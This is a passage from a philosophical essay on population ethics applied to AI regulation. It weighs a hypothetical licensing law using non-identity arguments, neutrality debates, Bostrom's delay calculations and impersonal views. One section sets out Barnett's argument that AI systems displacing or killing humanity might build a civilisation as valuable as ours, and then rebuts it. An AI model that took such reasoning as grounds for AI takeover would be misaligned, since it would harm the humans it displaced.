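Parfit once suggested that people in this position would waive their rights, since they are glad to be alive. Kumar grants that they cannot wholly regret a decision that they owe their existence to, but he replies that whether it was justified depends on how its makers treated the interests of future people, as far as they could foresee them at the time. So someone can be glad to exist and still blame the community for its carelessness.

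Contractualism may still give the wrong answer about the licensing law, for a reason unrelated to identity. Contractualists of this kind compare objections one at a time and don't add them up. A future person at 60 can complain that the legislature could have secured 80 for people in her position. But the 80-year-old woman who may die during the delay can complain that it could deprive her of hundreds of extra years of life. If advanced AI would extend life that far, her objection looks stronger than any single future person's, and the number of future people, though in the billions, makes no difference.

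Because Kumar's view leaves out the interest in existing, it also implies that only people who do live could object to a law that halved the size of every later generation without lowering anyone's welfare. They might object, for example, because a smaller society offered them less.

### Acting while the problem is unsolved

Policymakers cannot wait until philosophers agree on one of these accounts. One argument for acting anyway appeals to "moral overdetermination", where several independent reasons are each enough to require the same act. Suppose a boy separately promises his mother and his father that he will do his homework before dinner. He ought to do it even if he has doubts about one of the promises. Similarly, even if a government cannot explain how it could wrong the people of 2300, it may have another reason to do what they would want.

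The proposed reason concerns children who are already alive. People have a strong interest in being able to choose to raise children who will flourish, even if they never have any. Suppose a policy will make life much worse for some distant generation. The parents of that generation will be unable to raise flourishing children, so they will not fully flourish themselves. This means that their own parents could not raise fully flourishing children either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to children alive today. Those children exist whatever we now choose, so the non-identity problem does not prevent the policy from wronging them.

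Taken literally, this reasoning implies that nobody has ever had a fully flourishing life and that no policy could change that. Humanity will presumably have a last generation, whose members will be unable to raise flourishing children, and the same steps then apply to every generation before them. We can avoid this result by saying that the loss shrinks with each generation, but then a disaster six centuries from now hardly affects today's children. The argument may also fail to support the licensing law, because a life at 60 could well be a flourishing one. And since it concerns how well people's children could live, it gives no weight to how many later people there are.

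The general strategy is more convincing than this example of it. It is reasonable to act on a reason we understand, even if it is not the strongest one, unless we have grounds to think that stronger reasons count against the action. A government therefore does not need to decide which of Parfit's wide principle, Meacham's pairing and Kumar's contractualism is true before adopting a policy that all three support.

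### The aims that regain full weight

Preventing a lasting concentration of power is the clearest case. Imagine that a small group uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, and that for a thousand years everyone else lives at 40 instead of 80, with no say in government and no means of changing it. Because these lives are worth living, McMahan's asymmetry does not count against the regime. In the simplified population from section 2, a necessitarian would count harm equivalent to only about 47 years of everyone's life under the regime, less than 5% of the total. All thousand years count in full on Parfit's wide principle and on Meacham's. A rights theorist can object on behalf of every generation that lives without political freedom, and a contractualist can object that the burden on those generations is far heavier than anything the rulers would lose by sharing power.

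Rules that protect basic liberties or prevent mass poverty have the same broad support. So do safeguards against slow disasters like the one in the energy case, where a developer or government gains a little now by leaving a serious danger to later generations.

Fewer views support making good lives better. On the wide views and Hare's later argument, raising later generations from 60 to 80 matters as much as an equal gain to people now alive. On a rights-based account it may not matter at all, and on Kumar's account one living person's stronger objection can outweigh it. A legislature that relies on this 20-point gain to justify the licensing law therefore needs a wide view or something close to it.

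Digital minds are a harder case because a policy will often change how many of them there are. Suppose a company can run a million minds at a welfare level of 20. A rule like the one Bostrom and colleagues suggested would make it set money aside for each mind's care, so it could afford only 100,000 minds, all at 80. Meacham's pairing supports the rule, because without it 100,000 of the million minds would fall 60 points short of their counterparts. But suppose the company offered to run 100,000 minds at 80 and another 900,000 at 20, and the only alternative was to run the first 100,000 alone. Under Meacham's pairing, that offer would harm no one. To protect the other 900,000, a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for every mind, and could defend it on Kumar's account if life at 20 is a burden that a mind would have good reason to reject.

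## Whether adding good lives can be morally neutral

Like the discounter, most defenders of wide views still give no weight to the generations who will exist only if the licensing law prevents extinction. Both rely on neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, or that doing so is permitted but never required. If neutrality is true, a legislature can apparently leave those generations out when it adds up what the law would achieve.

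In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) shares the intuition behind neutrality but argues that neutrality is false, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better.

### One person at two levels of welfare

Three possible worlds differ only in whether a woman called Ruth exists and how well her life goes. She never exists in the first, has a wellbeing level of 50 in the second, and has a level of 70 in the third. If neutrality means that adding Ruth is *exactly as good* as not adding her, then the second and third worlds are each as good as the first, and therefore as good as each other. But Ruth is better off in the third world than in the second, and nobody else is worse off, so even a strict person-affecting theorist has to call the third world better.

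So at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense. If that level is 60, adding someone at 61 improves the world, which defeats the discounter's argument. People who believe in neutrality usually mean a range of levels, which Broome calls the neutral range. Its lower end is roughly where lives become bad. Some people think it excludes outstandingly good lives, and others think it has no upper end. To give later generations no weight, the discounter needs a range that covers nearly every good life those generations might live.

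The usual way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". Broome borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother in occupied France and escaping to fight for the Free French. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they were not equal either, since a slightly safer route to Britain would not have made leaving the better choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurate or incomparable. If the world without Ruth is incomparable both with her living at 50 and with her living at 70, then 70 can still be better than 50 without contradiction.

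### Greedy neutrality

Broome replies that neutrality of this kind is "greedy". Suppose a man has a welfare level of 80 and Ruth does not exist. Adding her at 50 is neutral, so it makes things no worse. Now suppose the man loses 10 points and Ruth gains 25, leaving him at 70 and her at 75. This is an improvement, because total welfare rises and is shared more equally. If the man alone at 80 were better than this outcome, it would also be better than the man at 80 with Ruth at 50, and adding Ruth would not have been neutral. So the man at 70 with Ruth at 75 is no worse than the man alone at 80.

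Yet if we compare those two outcomes directly, the man has lost 10 points, and the only other change is an added life that supposedly counts neither for nor against. The added life has cancelled the harm to him. Someone who ignored Ruth would conclude that his loss makes things worse. Broome infers that the common practice of ignoring added people is inconsistent with the idea people use to justify it.

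Added lives can also cancel benefits, even the survival of everyone now alive, as Mogensen's answer to Holtug suggested. Suppose a measure costs nothing and prevents an otherwise certain extinction. People now alive would have a lifetime welfare of 40 with the catastrophe and 70 without it. For simplicity, only one generation follows.

| | 8.2 billion people now alive | 10 billion later people |
|---|---|---|
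| Extinction | 40 | Never exist |
| Survival | 70 | 60 |
| Imagined alternative | 40 | 100 |

The alternative contains the same people as survival. Those now alive are worse off by 246 billion points in total, but the later people are better off by 400 billion, so the alternative seems better overall. If someone objects to the inequality, we can make the gain as large as we like by adding more later generations. So if survival were better than extinction, the alternative would be too. But neutrality implies that it isn't, because compared with extinction, the alternative only adds good lives and does nothing for people now alive. Survival is therefore not better than extinction either, although it gives every living person 30 more points.

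A narrower neutral range only postpones the difficulty. Broome describes a way to calculate with one. We choose a level n inside the range and count each person for the amount by which her welfare, w, exceeds n:

value = (w₁ − n) + (w₂ − n) + (w₃ − n) + …

We repeat this for every n in the range, and one outcome is better than another only if its value is higher each time. Suppose the range runs from 50 to 70, and a measure lowers extinction risk by eight percentage points and changes nothing else. Any later people live at 60. People now alive gain about 20 billion points in expectation (8% of 246 billion). Each later generation contains 0.8 billion more people in expectation, which adds 8 billion points if n is 50 and subtracts 8 billion if n is 70. After three generations, the measure gives a higher value for n = 50 but a lower one for n = 70, so we can no longer call it an improvement,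 even though it requires no sacrifice and protects everyone now alive.

The licensing law itself does better on this formula, because it gives full weight to the rise from 60 to 80 in the 80% of cases in which humanity survives either way. A strict discounter cannot give that rise full weight, since different people live at the two levels. She may have to treat the law as subtracting one set of people and adding another. She considers each change neutral, but together they may cancel out any good the law does for people now alive.

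Broome's own example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people and change the size of the population. He knows of no mechanism that would return the population to its earlier path, so he expects the change to last and become very large. If neutrality is greedy, the change could cancel the badness of all those deaths, and a tax reform would probably be neither good nor bad, whatever it did for living taxpayers. Broome finds this absurd and gives up neutrality.

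### Rabinowicz's defence

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this is a fault. He thinks Broome conflates two kinds of neutrality. A neutral change might leave the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case it could not cancel gains or losses from other changes, or it might only make the world neither better nor worse. Adding Ruth is neutral only in this second, weaker sense, so we have no reason to expect that we can ignore her when other things change too.

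Rabinowicz adds that Broome's theory has much the same problem. Broome believes that there is a single neutral level but that its location is indeterminate. Rabinowicz compares a world of two people, at welfare levels 30 and 40, with a world where those two and a hundred others are all at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the smaller population is worth 68 points and the larger one 204. If it is 3, the smaller is worth 64 and the larger nothing. So Broome has to say that it is indeterminate which is better, which is hardly easier to believe than that they are incomparable. Broome concedes that the two theories leave us with equally difficult practical choices.

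Broome also objects that incomparability looks like a fudge here, because Sartre's student faced a clash between two different values, whereas a world with Ruth in it contains more of the same kind of value. Rabinowicz answers with a general account of value on which one thing is better than another if we are *required* to prefer it. Sometimes we are permitted to prefer either, and then neither is better. On this account, it can be reasonable for one person to want Ruth to exist and for another not to.

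This is a good defence of neutrality, but it does not help the discounter. She wants to leave later generations out of the calculation, and Rabinowicz agrees with Broome that we cannot. On his account, a legislator who would sacrifice a great deal so that happy generations can exist may be making no mistake. The discounter's claim that governance *should* be weighed only by its effects on people now alive would then express one permissible preference among several.

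### Two arguments from Francis

The philosopher Tomi Francis uses a very similar comparison to argue that adding happy people is good. EJT presents it with these numbers:

| | 100 people who already exist | 10 billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 40 | Never exist |
| Equal welfare | 41 | 41 |
| Unequal welfare | 40 | 100 |

Suppose a hundred people have welfare 40, and ten billion more people could be added. Adding them with everyone at 41 seems better than adding nobody, because the original hundred each gain a point and the extra people have good lives. Having the hundred at 40 and the ten billion at 100 seems better still, because the hundred lose one point each while the ten billion each gain 59. So this unequal outcome is better than adding nobody. Since the hundred are at 40 in both cases, the improvement must come from the added happy lives.

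Francis also argues that creating a happier person is better than creating a less happy one. Suppose Adam already exists and there are three possible outcomes. In A, Adam's happiness is 99 and we create Eve at 100. In B, Adam is at 100 and we create Eve at 99. In C, Adam is at 99 and we create Steve at 1. A and B seem equally good. B seems better than C, since Adam is happier and Eve is far happier than Steve. So A must also be better than C, although it is no better for Adam.

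Both arguments assume that a gain to someone who already exists makes an outcome better even when the choice also affects who else exists. Someone who accepts greedy neutrality can deny this, but must then say that making a hundred people happier while also adding ten billion good lives may be no improvement.

She could instead say that the available options affect which outcome is better. Equal welfare would be better than adding nobody if those were the only options, but not if the extra people could have had 100, because then living at 41 harms them. EJT is unconvinced, because giving a stranger £10 when you could have given £11 harms him only in a technical sense, and people at 41 have hardly suffered an injustice when everybody else is at 41 too. A more drastic reply is to deny that "better than" is transitive. *Anonymity and non-identity cases* cites Roberts, Voorhoeve and Frick as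 disputing that betterness is independent of the available options, and Temkin and Rachels as arguing against transitivity.

### Thornley's dilemma for narrow views

Broome thinks neutrality might still hold as a claim about responsibility, namely that governments may ignore their effects on population size even when those effects make the world better or worse. Thornley argues against this version. He counts a view as person-affecting if it permits but never requires us to create people with good lives, all else equal.

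Suppose we must create either Amy at 1, which is barely a good life, or Bobby at 100. Thornley calls this choice One-Shot Non-Identity. Narrow views permit either, and wide views require us to create Bobby. In Expanded Non-Identity, we can also create both:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow theorist might say that we may still create Amy alone. But creating both is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life, and leaves the two equally well off. The theorist could object that creating both harms Bobby, who might have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, not Amy alone, because Bobby would then have no life at all.

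Or she might say that we may create both, which means lowering Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to give Amy a mediocre life. Person-affecting theorists often accuse totalists of making people worse off so that more people can exist, yet a totalist would forbid this choice because it reduces total welfare from 100 to 20. She could point out that Bobby's existence depends on our choice. Thornley replies that we should not make a particular person much worse off merely because we could also have chosen not to create him.

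The remaining verdict is that we must create Bobby alone. But creating Amy alone was permissible before, and under this verdict it becomes wrong because of a new option that is itself wrong to choose. Thornley compares this to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter says there is also cherry.

This last verdict seems the best one for a narrow theorist. She can explain it by saying that once both can exist, creating Amy alone leaves Amy with a complaint, because Amy could have had 10 instead of 1. Thornley objects that creating Bobby instead does Amy no good, so her complaint "backfires" and counts against creating her at all. The theorist can reply with Frick's comparison with promises. I have a reason not to make you a promise I would break, even if you gain nothing from my not making it.

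Thornley's objection has more force in the case of twins. Suppose a couple can have no children or have twins, one at 99 and the other at 100, and can choose which twin gets the extra point. Whichever they choose, one twin could have been better off, so a rule that only minimises harm again implies that the couple should have no children. To avoid this, the theorist needs a rule under which a complaint doesn't count if meeting it would have made another existing person worse off by the same amount. The twin at 99 then has no complaint, but Amy still does, because in the outcome where she lives alone, nobody else exists whose interests could justify her shortfall.

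With that rule, defenders of narrow views can answer Expanded Non-Identity, but they must reject the principle that adding an impermissible option never makes a permissible one wrong. Necessitarians already have to reject a similar principle, because a proposed ban on advanced AI changes whom they count when they compare licensing with no law.

### The dilemma for wide views

Wide views avoid this problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start, but they have trouble when we make the choices one at a time. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide whether to create Amy at 1 or create nobody. Once that decision is final, we decide whether to create Bobby at 100 or create nobody. Each choice on its own is between adding one good life and adding none, so any person-affecting view permits either answer. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we get the result that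 wide views forbid in the single choice.

Thornley illustrates this with two levers, but the problem is easier to see with two bills in a legislature. A permission bill would let one company create a million digital minds at welfare level 1. A ban would stop another company from creating a million different minds at level 100. Neither bill affects anyone else. A *permissive* wide view lets the legislature pass the permission bill on Monday and the ban on Tuesday. If the two are combined in a single bill, however, the legislature must choose between the minds at 1 and the minds at 100, and wide views forbid passing it. The same minds exist at the same levels whether the measures pass separately or together, so the difference seems merely procedural.

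A *restrictive* wide view forbids the whole sequence, so what we may do now depends on what we did long ago. If a friend asks you whether she should have a child, you have to ask about her earlier decisions. If she once had a child with a worse life than this one would have, she must have this one too. If she once declined to have a child who would have had an even better life, she must not have this one, even if its life would be wonderful.

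Thornley argues that no wide view can escape both problems. In terms of the bills, his proof runs as follows:

1. Passing the combined bill is wrong, according to any wide view.
2. If combining the bills makes no moral difference, passing them separately is also wrong.
3. So once the permission bill has passed, passing the ban is wrong.
4. If earlier votes make no moral difference, passing the ban is wrong even if nobody ever proposed the permission bill.
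5. But passing the ban only prevents good lives, and a person-affecting view must permit that.

A defender of wide views therefore has to accept that either combining the bills or the earlier vote matters. The philosopher Olle Risberg suggests that combining the bills might matter because it removes the options of creating both groups and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case in which we choose among four buttons, which create Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even though the button for Bobby alone is also available, which goes against the spirit of a wide view.

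Letting earlier choices matter is more promising. Many philosophers think that a person should sometimes adopt a plan and stick to it, even if she could have chosen differently without the plan. Thornley allows this in general but asks for whose sake we would have to create Bobby after creating Amy. It cannot be for Amy's sake, because her life will be the same either way. Meacham's rule, for instance, forbids creating Amy in the single choice because she falls 99 points short of her counterpart. Once she exists, the rule pairs her with herself, and Bobby becomes an extra person whom we may decline to create. If we must instead create Bobby for his own sake, that reason applies whether or not we created Amy.

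The third step of the proof is open to doubt, because the fault may lie in the earlier choice. An employer who wants one new engineer and hires a poor one in January, knowing that an excellent one will apply in June, makes his mistake when he hires the first, not when he turns the second away. Similarly, parents who want only one child may act wrongly if they create Amy when they know they could have Bobby later. Thornley objects that, on such views, whether the parents may create Amy depends on what they intend to do afterwards. He doubts that intentions affect what is permissible, especially intentions that are neither good nor bad in themselves. Wide theorists must either hold that even such intentions can affect what is permissible or say that what the parents foresee is enough.

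Lukas Gloor, replying to EJT's post, would also adopt a view between the permissive and restrictive ones. He denies that there is an objective fact about what is best for people who might never exist. He says someone can care mainly about people who exist or surely will, and owe possible people only a minimum of decency, much as ordinary morality forbids parents from doing certain things without specifying what would be best. If he is right, we should not expect a complete theory of cases like Amy and Bobby. But Gloor's minimum has to cover a state that repeatedly chooses worse lives over better ones, and his comparison with parents does not establish how much better lives must be before the state has to choose them.

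### The fission problem

Thornley also argues from fission. Suppose Anna can either live on undivided with a welfare of 80 or divide into a million people who each have a welfare of 1. If all of them continue Anna's life and their welfare counts as hers, dividing gives her a total welfare of a million. A person-affecting theorist who wants what is best for Anna may then have to recommend dividing, and even ask other people to make large sacrifices to make it possible. Critics of totalism object to a similar result, that enough lives barely worth living outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. The theorist can avoid recommending division by treating most of the million as extra people, but then she disregards benefits to someone who already exists, which goes against the reason for holding a person-affecting view.

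A commenter on Thornley's summary finds Anna's case much less troubling than the totalist one, because dividing is worse for nobody. Dividing is like choosing an enormously long life that is barely worth living over a shorter, wonderful one, and if that choice is a mistake, the mistake is in how we add up welfare within a life. This seems a fair answer as long as only Anna is involved, though it does not explain why others should make sacrifices for her million successors but not for a million new people.

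Thornley also has some sympathy for a shorter argument, though he does not rely on it. On a person-affecting view, what we ought to do can depend on whether two beings are the same person. He thinks we cannot discover the answers to such questions, at most stipulate them, and that our obligations surely cannot depend on a stipulation. A critic might reply that some obligations do, since a merged company's debts depend on whether it counts as the same company, which is partly a matter of stipulation. But we invented that convention to settle who pays, whereas the person-affecting theorist needs identity to matter before anyone adopts a convention about it.

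### What the argument implies about extinction

Thornley concludes from the non-identity dilemma that we must create people with good lives when all else is equal. He adds that, in practice, this plausibly means individuals and governments should be doing more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century.

Thornley needs further premises to reach that conclusion. All else is rarely equal, so we have to weigh the reason to create good lives against the burdens of prevention. That reason might be strong enough to decide a choice that burdens nobody, yet too weak to justify a five-year delay that would lead to the deaths of some people now alive. Thornley says only that *many* of the rival views add a reason to prevent extinction, and averagism may not if later lives would be below the average. The additional reason is strong only if there would be many future people and most of them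 would live well. More spending would also have to lower the risk, which becomes harder once governments have paid for the cheapest measures.

EJT thinks that if person-affecting views are true, people in the effective altruism movement probably spend far too much on risks of this kind. Neutrality alone doesn't imply this, because Shulman and Thornley's budget would be worth its cost to Americans already alive if it lowered the risk by as much as they expect. If person-affecting views are false, EJT also sees a danger that humanity will safely survive the arrival of advanced AI but then create far too few happy people. A legislature that accepted this would have to consider how its AI laws affect the number of people who will exist, as well as whether anyone survives.

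## What impersonal views recommend, and how to choose when unsure

How much a legislature should value additional lives depends on which impersonal view it accepts. Suppose that N people ever live and that their lifetime welfare is w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The three best-known views measure the value of an outcome as follows:

- Total view: w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …
- Average view: (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)/N
- Critical-level view: (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + (w₃ − α) + …

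The critical level, α, is the level of welfare above which adding a person improves the world. The formula is the one Broome uses for the neutral range, but with a single level instead of many. If α is zero, the formula gives the total view.

In the licensing example, each later generation has ten billion people if humanity survives. On the total view, a later generation has an expected value of 480 billion points without the law (an 80% chance of ten billion people at 60 points each) and 704 billion with it (an 88% chance of ten billion people at 80 points each). The average view also needs figures for everyone else who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion people lived in the past at an average of 30 points, people now alive have 70 if humanity survives and 40 if it doesn't, and 100 later generations could follow. The table shows the change in value from the law, and from a measure that lowers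 extinction risk by the same eight percentage points but leaves later generations at 60. The table leaves out the harm done by delay.

| View | Licensing law | Lower extinction risk only |
|---|---|---|
| Total, per later generation | +224 billion | +48 billion |
| Critical level of 50, per later generation | +184 billion | +8 billion |
| Critical level of 70, per later generation | +168 billion | −8 billion |
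| Average, over everyone who ever lives | +18 | +2 |

All of these views support the law, mainly because it improves life in the 80% of cases in which humanity survives either way. They disagree about the other measure. If the critical level is 70, lives at 60 make the world worse, so the critical-level view opposes adding more of them. The average view supports the measure only because later people would live better than past people did. If past people had lived at an average of 65, the average view would oppose it.

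Delay does not change what the total view recommends. In Bostrom's 2026 model, if success gives people 1,400 years of life, the law shortens the life of the average person now alive by 26 years. If each year is worth one point, the 8.2 billion people now alive lose about 213 billion points in total, which is less than a single later generation gains.

### Ten million years of delay

In 2003, Bostrom made a much more extreme comparison on behalf of utilitarians who accept the total view. He supposed that humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would then lose roughly that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If people could run minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss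 would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. He counts as existential any catastrophe that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years (Bostrom says "over 10 million years").

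On the same assumptions, the licensing law would lose about 5 × 10²¹ lives through its five-year delay but save 16 million times as many by reducing risk by eight points.

The comparison depends on how long the future could be, not on how many people a star can support, because that number affects both sides equally. If humanity could last only a million years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of delay. If it could last only a thousand, one point would be worth ten years, and the law's eight points would be worth 80. The conclusion is therefore more robust than the astronomical figures suggest, though it assumes that most later lives would be good and that the delay lowers the risk.

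### The case for longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill, whose Stakes Principle Mogensen disputes, think that the far future should usually decide what we do, and one does not have to be a utilitarian to agree with them. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, credits them with an argument similar to this one:

1. The long-term future concerns an enormous number of people, perhaps 10²⁴.
2. We should care as much about those people as about our contemporaries.
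3. We can affect whether they exist and how well they live. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10²⁴ people affects 10¹⁵ of them in expectation.
4. If we can expect to affect that many people, we ought to do so, and our reasons outweigh almost any others.

Riedener illustrates the conclusion with a choice between helping Ukraine against the Russian invasion and spending the money on AI safety. If the argument is right, the United States should choose whichever option does more for people in the distant future, and the 43 million Ukrainians are practically irrelevant to the decision.

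The discounter rejects the second premise because most of these people are contingent. Riedener rejects it partly because he thinks it would be inauthentic to care as much about people a million years from now as about our contemporaries. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen although meditation bores her and she does not really believe the philosophy. Her life is inauthentic because she organises it around something whose value she does not appreciate. Riedener thinks we would be in a similar position, since the friendships, art and projects of people in the far future may be so unlike ours that we cannot appreciate what is good in them. He also argues that helping them would add less meaning to our own lives than helping people we live among. He still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

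This is a better argument about how a person should live than about what a state should do. Leah's pretence is bad for Leah, but a legislature has no inner life that its laws could conflict with. The argument also applies only to the very distant future. We can easily imagine what people will value in 2150, and on the total view, the benefits to a single generation of such people are enough to justify passing the licensing law.

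### What it costs to accept an impersonal view

Parfit used the name *the repugnant conclusion* for the claim that, for any world, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, calls it the most prominent objection to the total view. Ten billion people with 80 points of wellbeing each have 800 billion points in total, and 900 billion people with 1 point each have 900 billion, so the second population is better on the total view. If digital minds turn out to be cheap to run, a company might be able to create such a population.

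A positive critical level, α, avoids this. If α is 50, each life at 1 counts as −49, so the larger population is far worse than the smaller one. But creating one miserable person can then be better than creating several people with good lives, since one person at −100 counts as −150, while ten people at 30 count as −200. The average view has the same problem. Adding one person at −100 to ten billion people at 80 lowers the average less than adding ten people at 60.

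Philosophers have proved that we cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting some other principle, as Budolfson and Spears (2022) put it in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*. The repugnant conclusion is a serious objection to the total view, but every rival theory therefore has to accept some troubling conclusion of this kind.

People alive today also matter very little by comparison. If a hundred quadrillion people could live after us, as in Thornley's example, and their lives would be as good as ours, then raising the chance of that future by one in 12 million is worth as much as 8.2 billion lives. Barnett finds this result ghastly.

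Greaves and Ord (2017) stress in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that someone who accepts the total view can still hold that we may not violate rights to bring about the best outcome. But such a constraint protects living people from only some harms. A health ministry dividing its budget between hospitals and AI safety violates nobody's rights however it splits the money, and the total view implies that it should spend almost everything on whichever does more for the distant future.

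### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average view often lets the interests of future people outweigh those of the living. This happens even though an average does not grow without limit as more people are added.

They call a view *additive* if each life contributes a separate amount and the value of the world is the sum of these amounts. The total and critical-level views are additive, but the average view is not. They then consider a *background population*, made up of those whose existence and welfare are the same whatever we choose. Suppose this population has Z members with average welfare z, and we add F people with average welfare f. The average for the whole world changes by

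F(f − z)/(Z + F)

If Z is much larger than F, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do. The change is then nearly proportional to F(f − z), which is what the critical-level view gives if the critical level is z. Twice as many good lives count for about twice as much, as on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several egalitarian views, and for "variable value" views, on which each additional life adds less than the one before.

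The actual background population may be very large, because animals can have welfare too. In the 2020 preprint, Tarsney and Thomas cautiously suppose that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them die each year. That comes to about 660 quadrillion mammals. Even if each one counts for less than a human because of its shorter life and smaller brain, together they are equivalent to about 23 trillion people.

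The preprint also gives an example of how much the background population matters. Ten billion people live at welfare level 1, and we can either raise them to 1.5 or prevent a catastrophe so that 10¹⁷ later people live at 2. On the average view, preventing the catastrophe is about twice as good if there is no background population. It is about 4,000 times as good with a background population of ten trillion at an average welfare of 0, and about 40 million times as good with one of 10²⁰, which almost exactly matches the critical-level view.

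So a legislator who accepts the average view may have to treat extinction much as a believer in the total view does. The background population also determines which added lives count as improvements. If it consists mostly of small animals whose lives average about zero, adding nearly any good human life raises the average. But humanity's survival could lower the average if most of the background population belongs to alien civilisations living far better than we do.

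One reply is to average only over those whom our choices might affect, which leaves out the dead. Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better. Two people who accept this restricted view could also work against each other, even if they agree on all the facts, because the one who chooses later leaves out more of the past. These objections are fair, but it is hard to believe that the case for an AI law depends on how well prehistoric mammals lived, and that seems a good reason to doubt the average view itself. The result does not affect presentists or necessitarians, who add up only the welfare of the people they count.

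### When impersonal views oppose a restriction

Most of these calculations favour caution about AI, but that result depends on the facts they assume. On the total view, a delay that doesn't lower existential risk or improve later lives is a loss. A law that sends development to a less careful country may even raise the risk, which is worse still on this view if later lives would be good.

A temporary restriction may also become permanent. Suppose that nearly all the value of the future depends on settling other stars, and that we cannot do so without advanced AI. A permanent ban would then be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even if everybody on Earth lived comfortably under it. If the licensing law's only benefit were to lower extinction risk from 20% to 12%, a 9% chance that it would become a permanent ban would cancel that benefit. Because the law also raises later welfare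 from 60 to 80, it is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 32%.

Impersonal views disagree most sharply about rules that protect digital minds by limiting how many can be created. For example, a company might be able to run a million minds at a welfare level of 20, or only 100,000 at 80 if a rule makes it set aside money for their care. On the total view, the rule does harm, because it reduces total welfare from 20 million points to 8 million. On a critical-level view that subtracts 50 points for each mind, the rule does a great deal of good, because it raises the total from −30 million to 3 million. A regulator who drops premise 2 of the discounting argument still has to choose between these views before she knows whether to regulate.

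### Barnett on AI successors

In 2025, Barnett argued that many supporters of delay misapply Bostrom's comparison. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave no later civilisation, so all future value would be lost, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own, with vast numbers of minds whose lives were good. A utilitarian who counts all welfare equally has no reason to prefer human minds to these AI minds. Barnett compares this replacement to the one that already happens over a century, as one generation dies and another takes over the world.

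He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But he thinks the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species, which utilitarians should reject. Without that preference, he says, the main question is whether people now alive should accept the risk of extinction for the sake of faster medical progress.

One reply is that AI systems might not be conscious. If they have no experiences, on most theories of welfare nothing can go well or badly for them, and a civilisation of such systems would be worth no more than an empty planet. Barnett answers that many people who favour delay accept functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Functionalists have little reason to deny that an AI could be conscious.

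Critics also argue that AI successors would not care about what we care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by our standards. Barnett asks whose standards these are, since humans disagree about what matters. He also says that nobody has good evidence about what goals advanced AI systems would have. They might do more or less than we would to promote welfare, so he concludes that we should suspend judgment.

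However, suspending judgment does not support haste if we still think an AI civilisation would probably be somewhat less valuable than ours. Suppose there is a 50% chance that our successors would have no experiences and a 50% chance that their future would be exactly as good as ours. Preventing a takeover then saves half the value of the future in expectation, and a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk is still worth about five million years of delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, the licensing law's five-year delay would be worthwhile unless the expected value of an AI civilisation were above that of our own or within about one part in 16 million of it.

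Barnett's argument therefore depends on the claim that successors would do at least as well as we would. They might, because digital minds could be far more numerous than humans and capable of greater happiness. In the licensing example, later generations do better under the law as long as an AI civilisation would have less than about 2.8 trillion points of welfare per generation, which is the total for 35 billion minds at 80 points each. Digital minds that take few resources to run could easily exceed that total, but so could digital minds created by a surviving humanity. If a system had killed eight billion people, that would also be some evidence that it cared little about the welfare of others, though not evidence of how it would treat its own kind.

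Barnett has shown that, on the total view, human extinction is not enough to establish that nearly all future value is lost, and that much depends on what our successors would be like. This doesn't reassure anyone who counts only people now alive, because those people's deaths are just as bad for them whoever comes afterwards.

### Ten per cent credence in the total view

Few people who have followed these arguments will be certain which view is right. *Credence* is someone's confidence in a claim, from 0% to 100%. Suppose a legislator has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in presentism.

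She could follow the view she finds most likely, but Greaves and Ord think this works badly when there are many candidates. If she gives her favourite theory only 10% credence, she might choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another. They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by choosing the option with the highest *expected moral value*. To calculate this, we multiply the value each view gives an option by our credence in that view and add the results. We already think this way when we lock a bicycle that probably wouldn't be stolen.

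To apply the method, the legislator has to compare points on one view with points on the other. The two views here agree that a benefit to someone now alive is valuable and disagree only about whether other people count, so she can give a point of welfare for a living person the same value on both. With Bostrom's 1,400 years and his exaggerated death rate, the licensing law has this expected moral value, in billions of points:

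10% × (224 × number of later generations − 213) − 90% × 213

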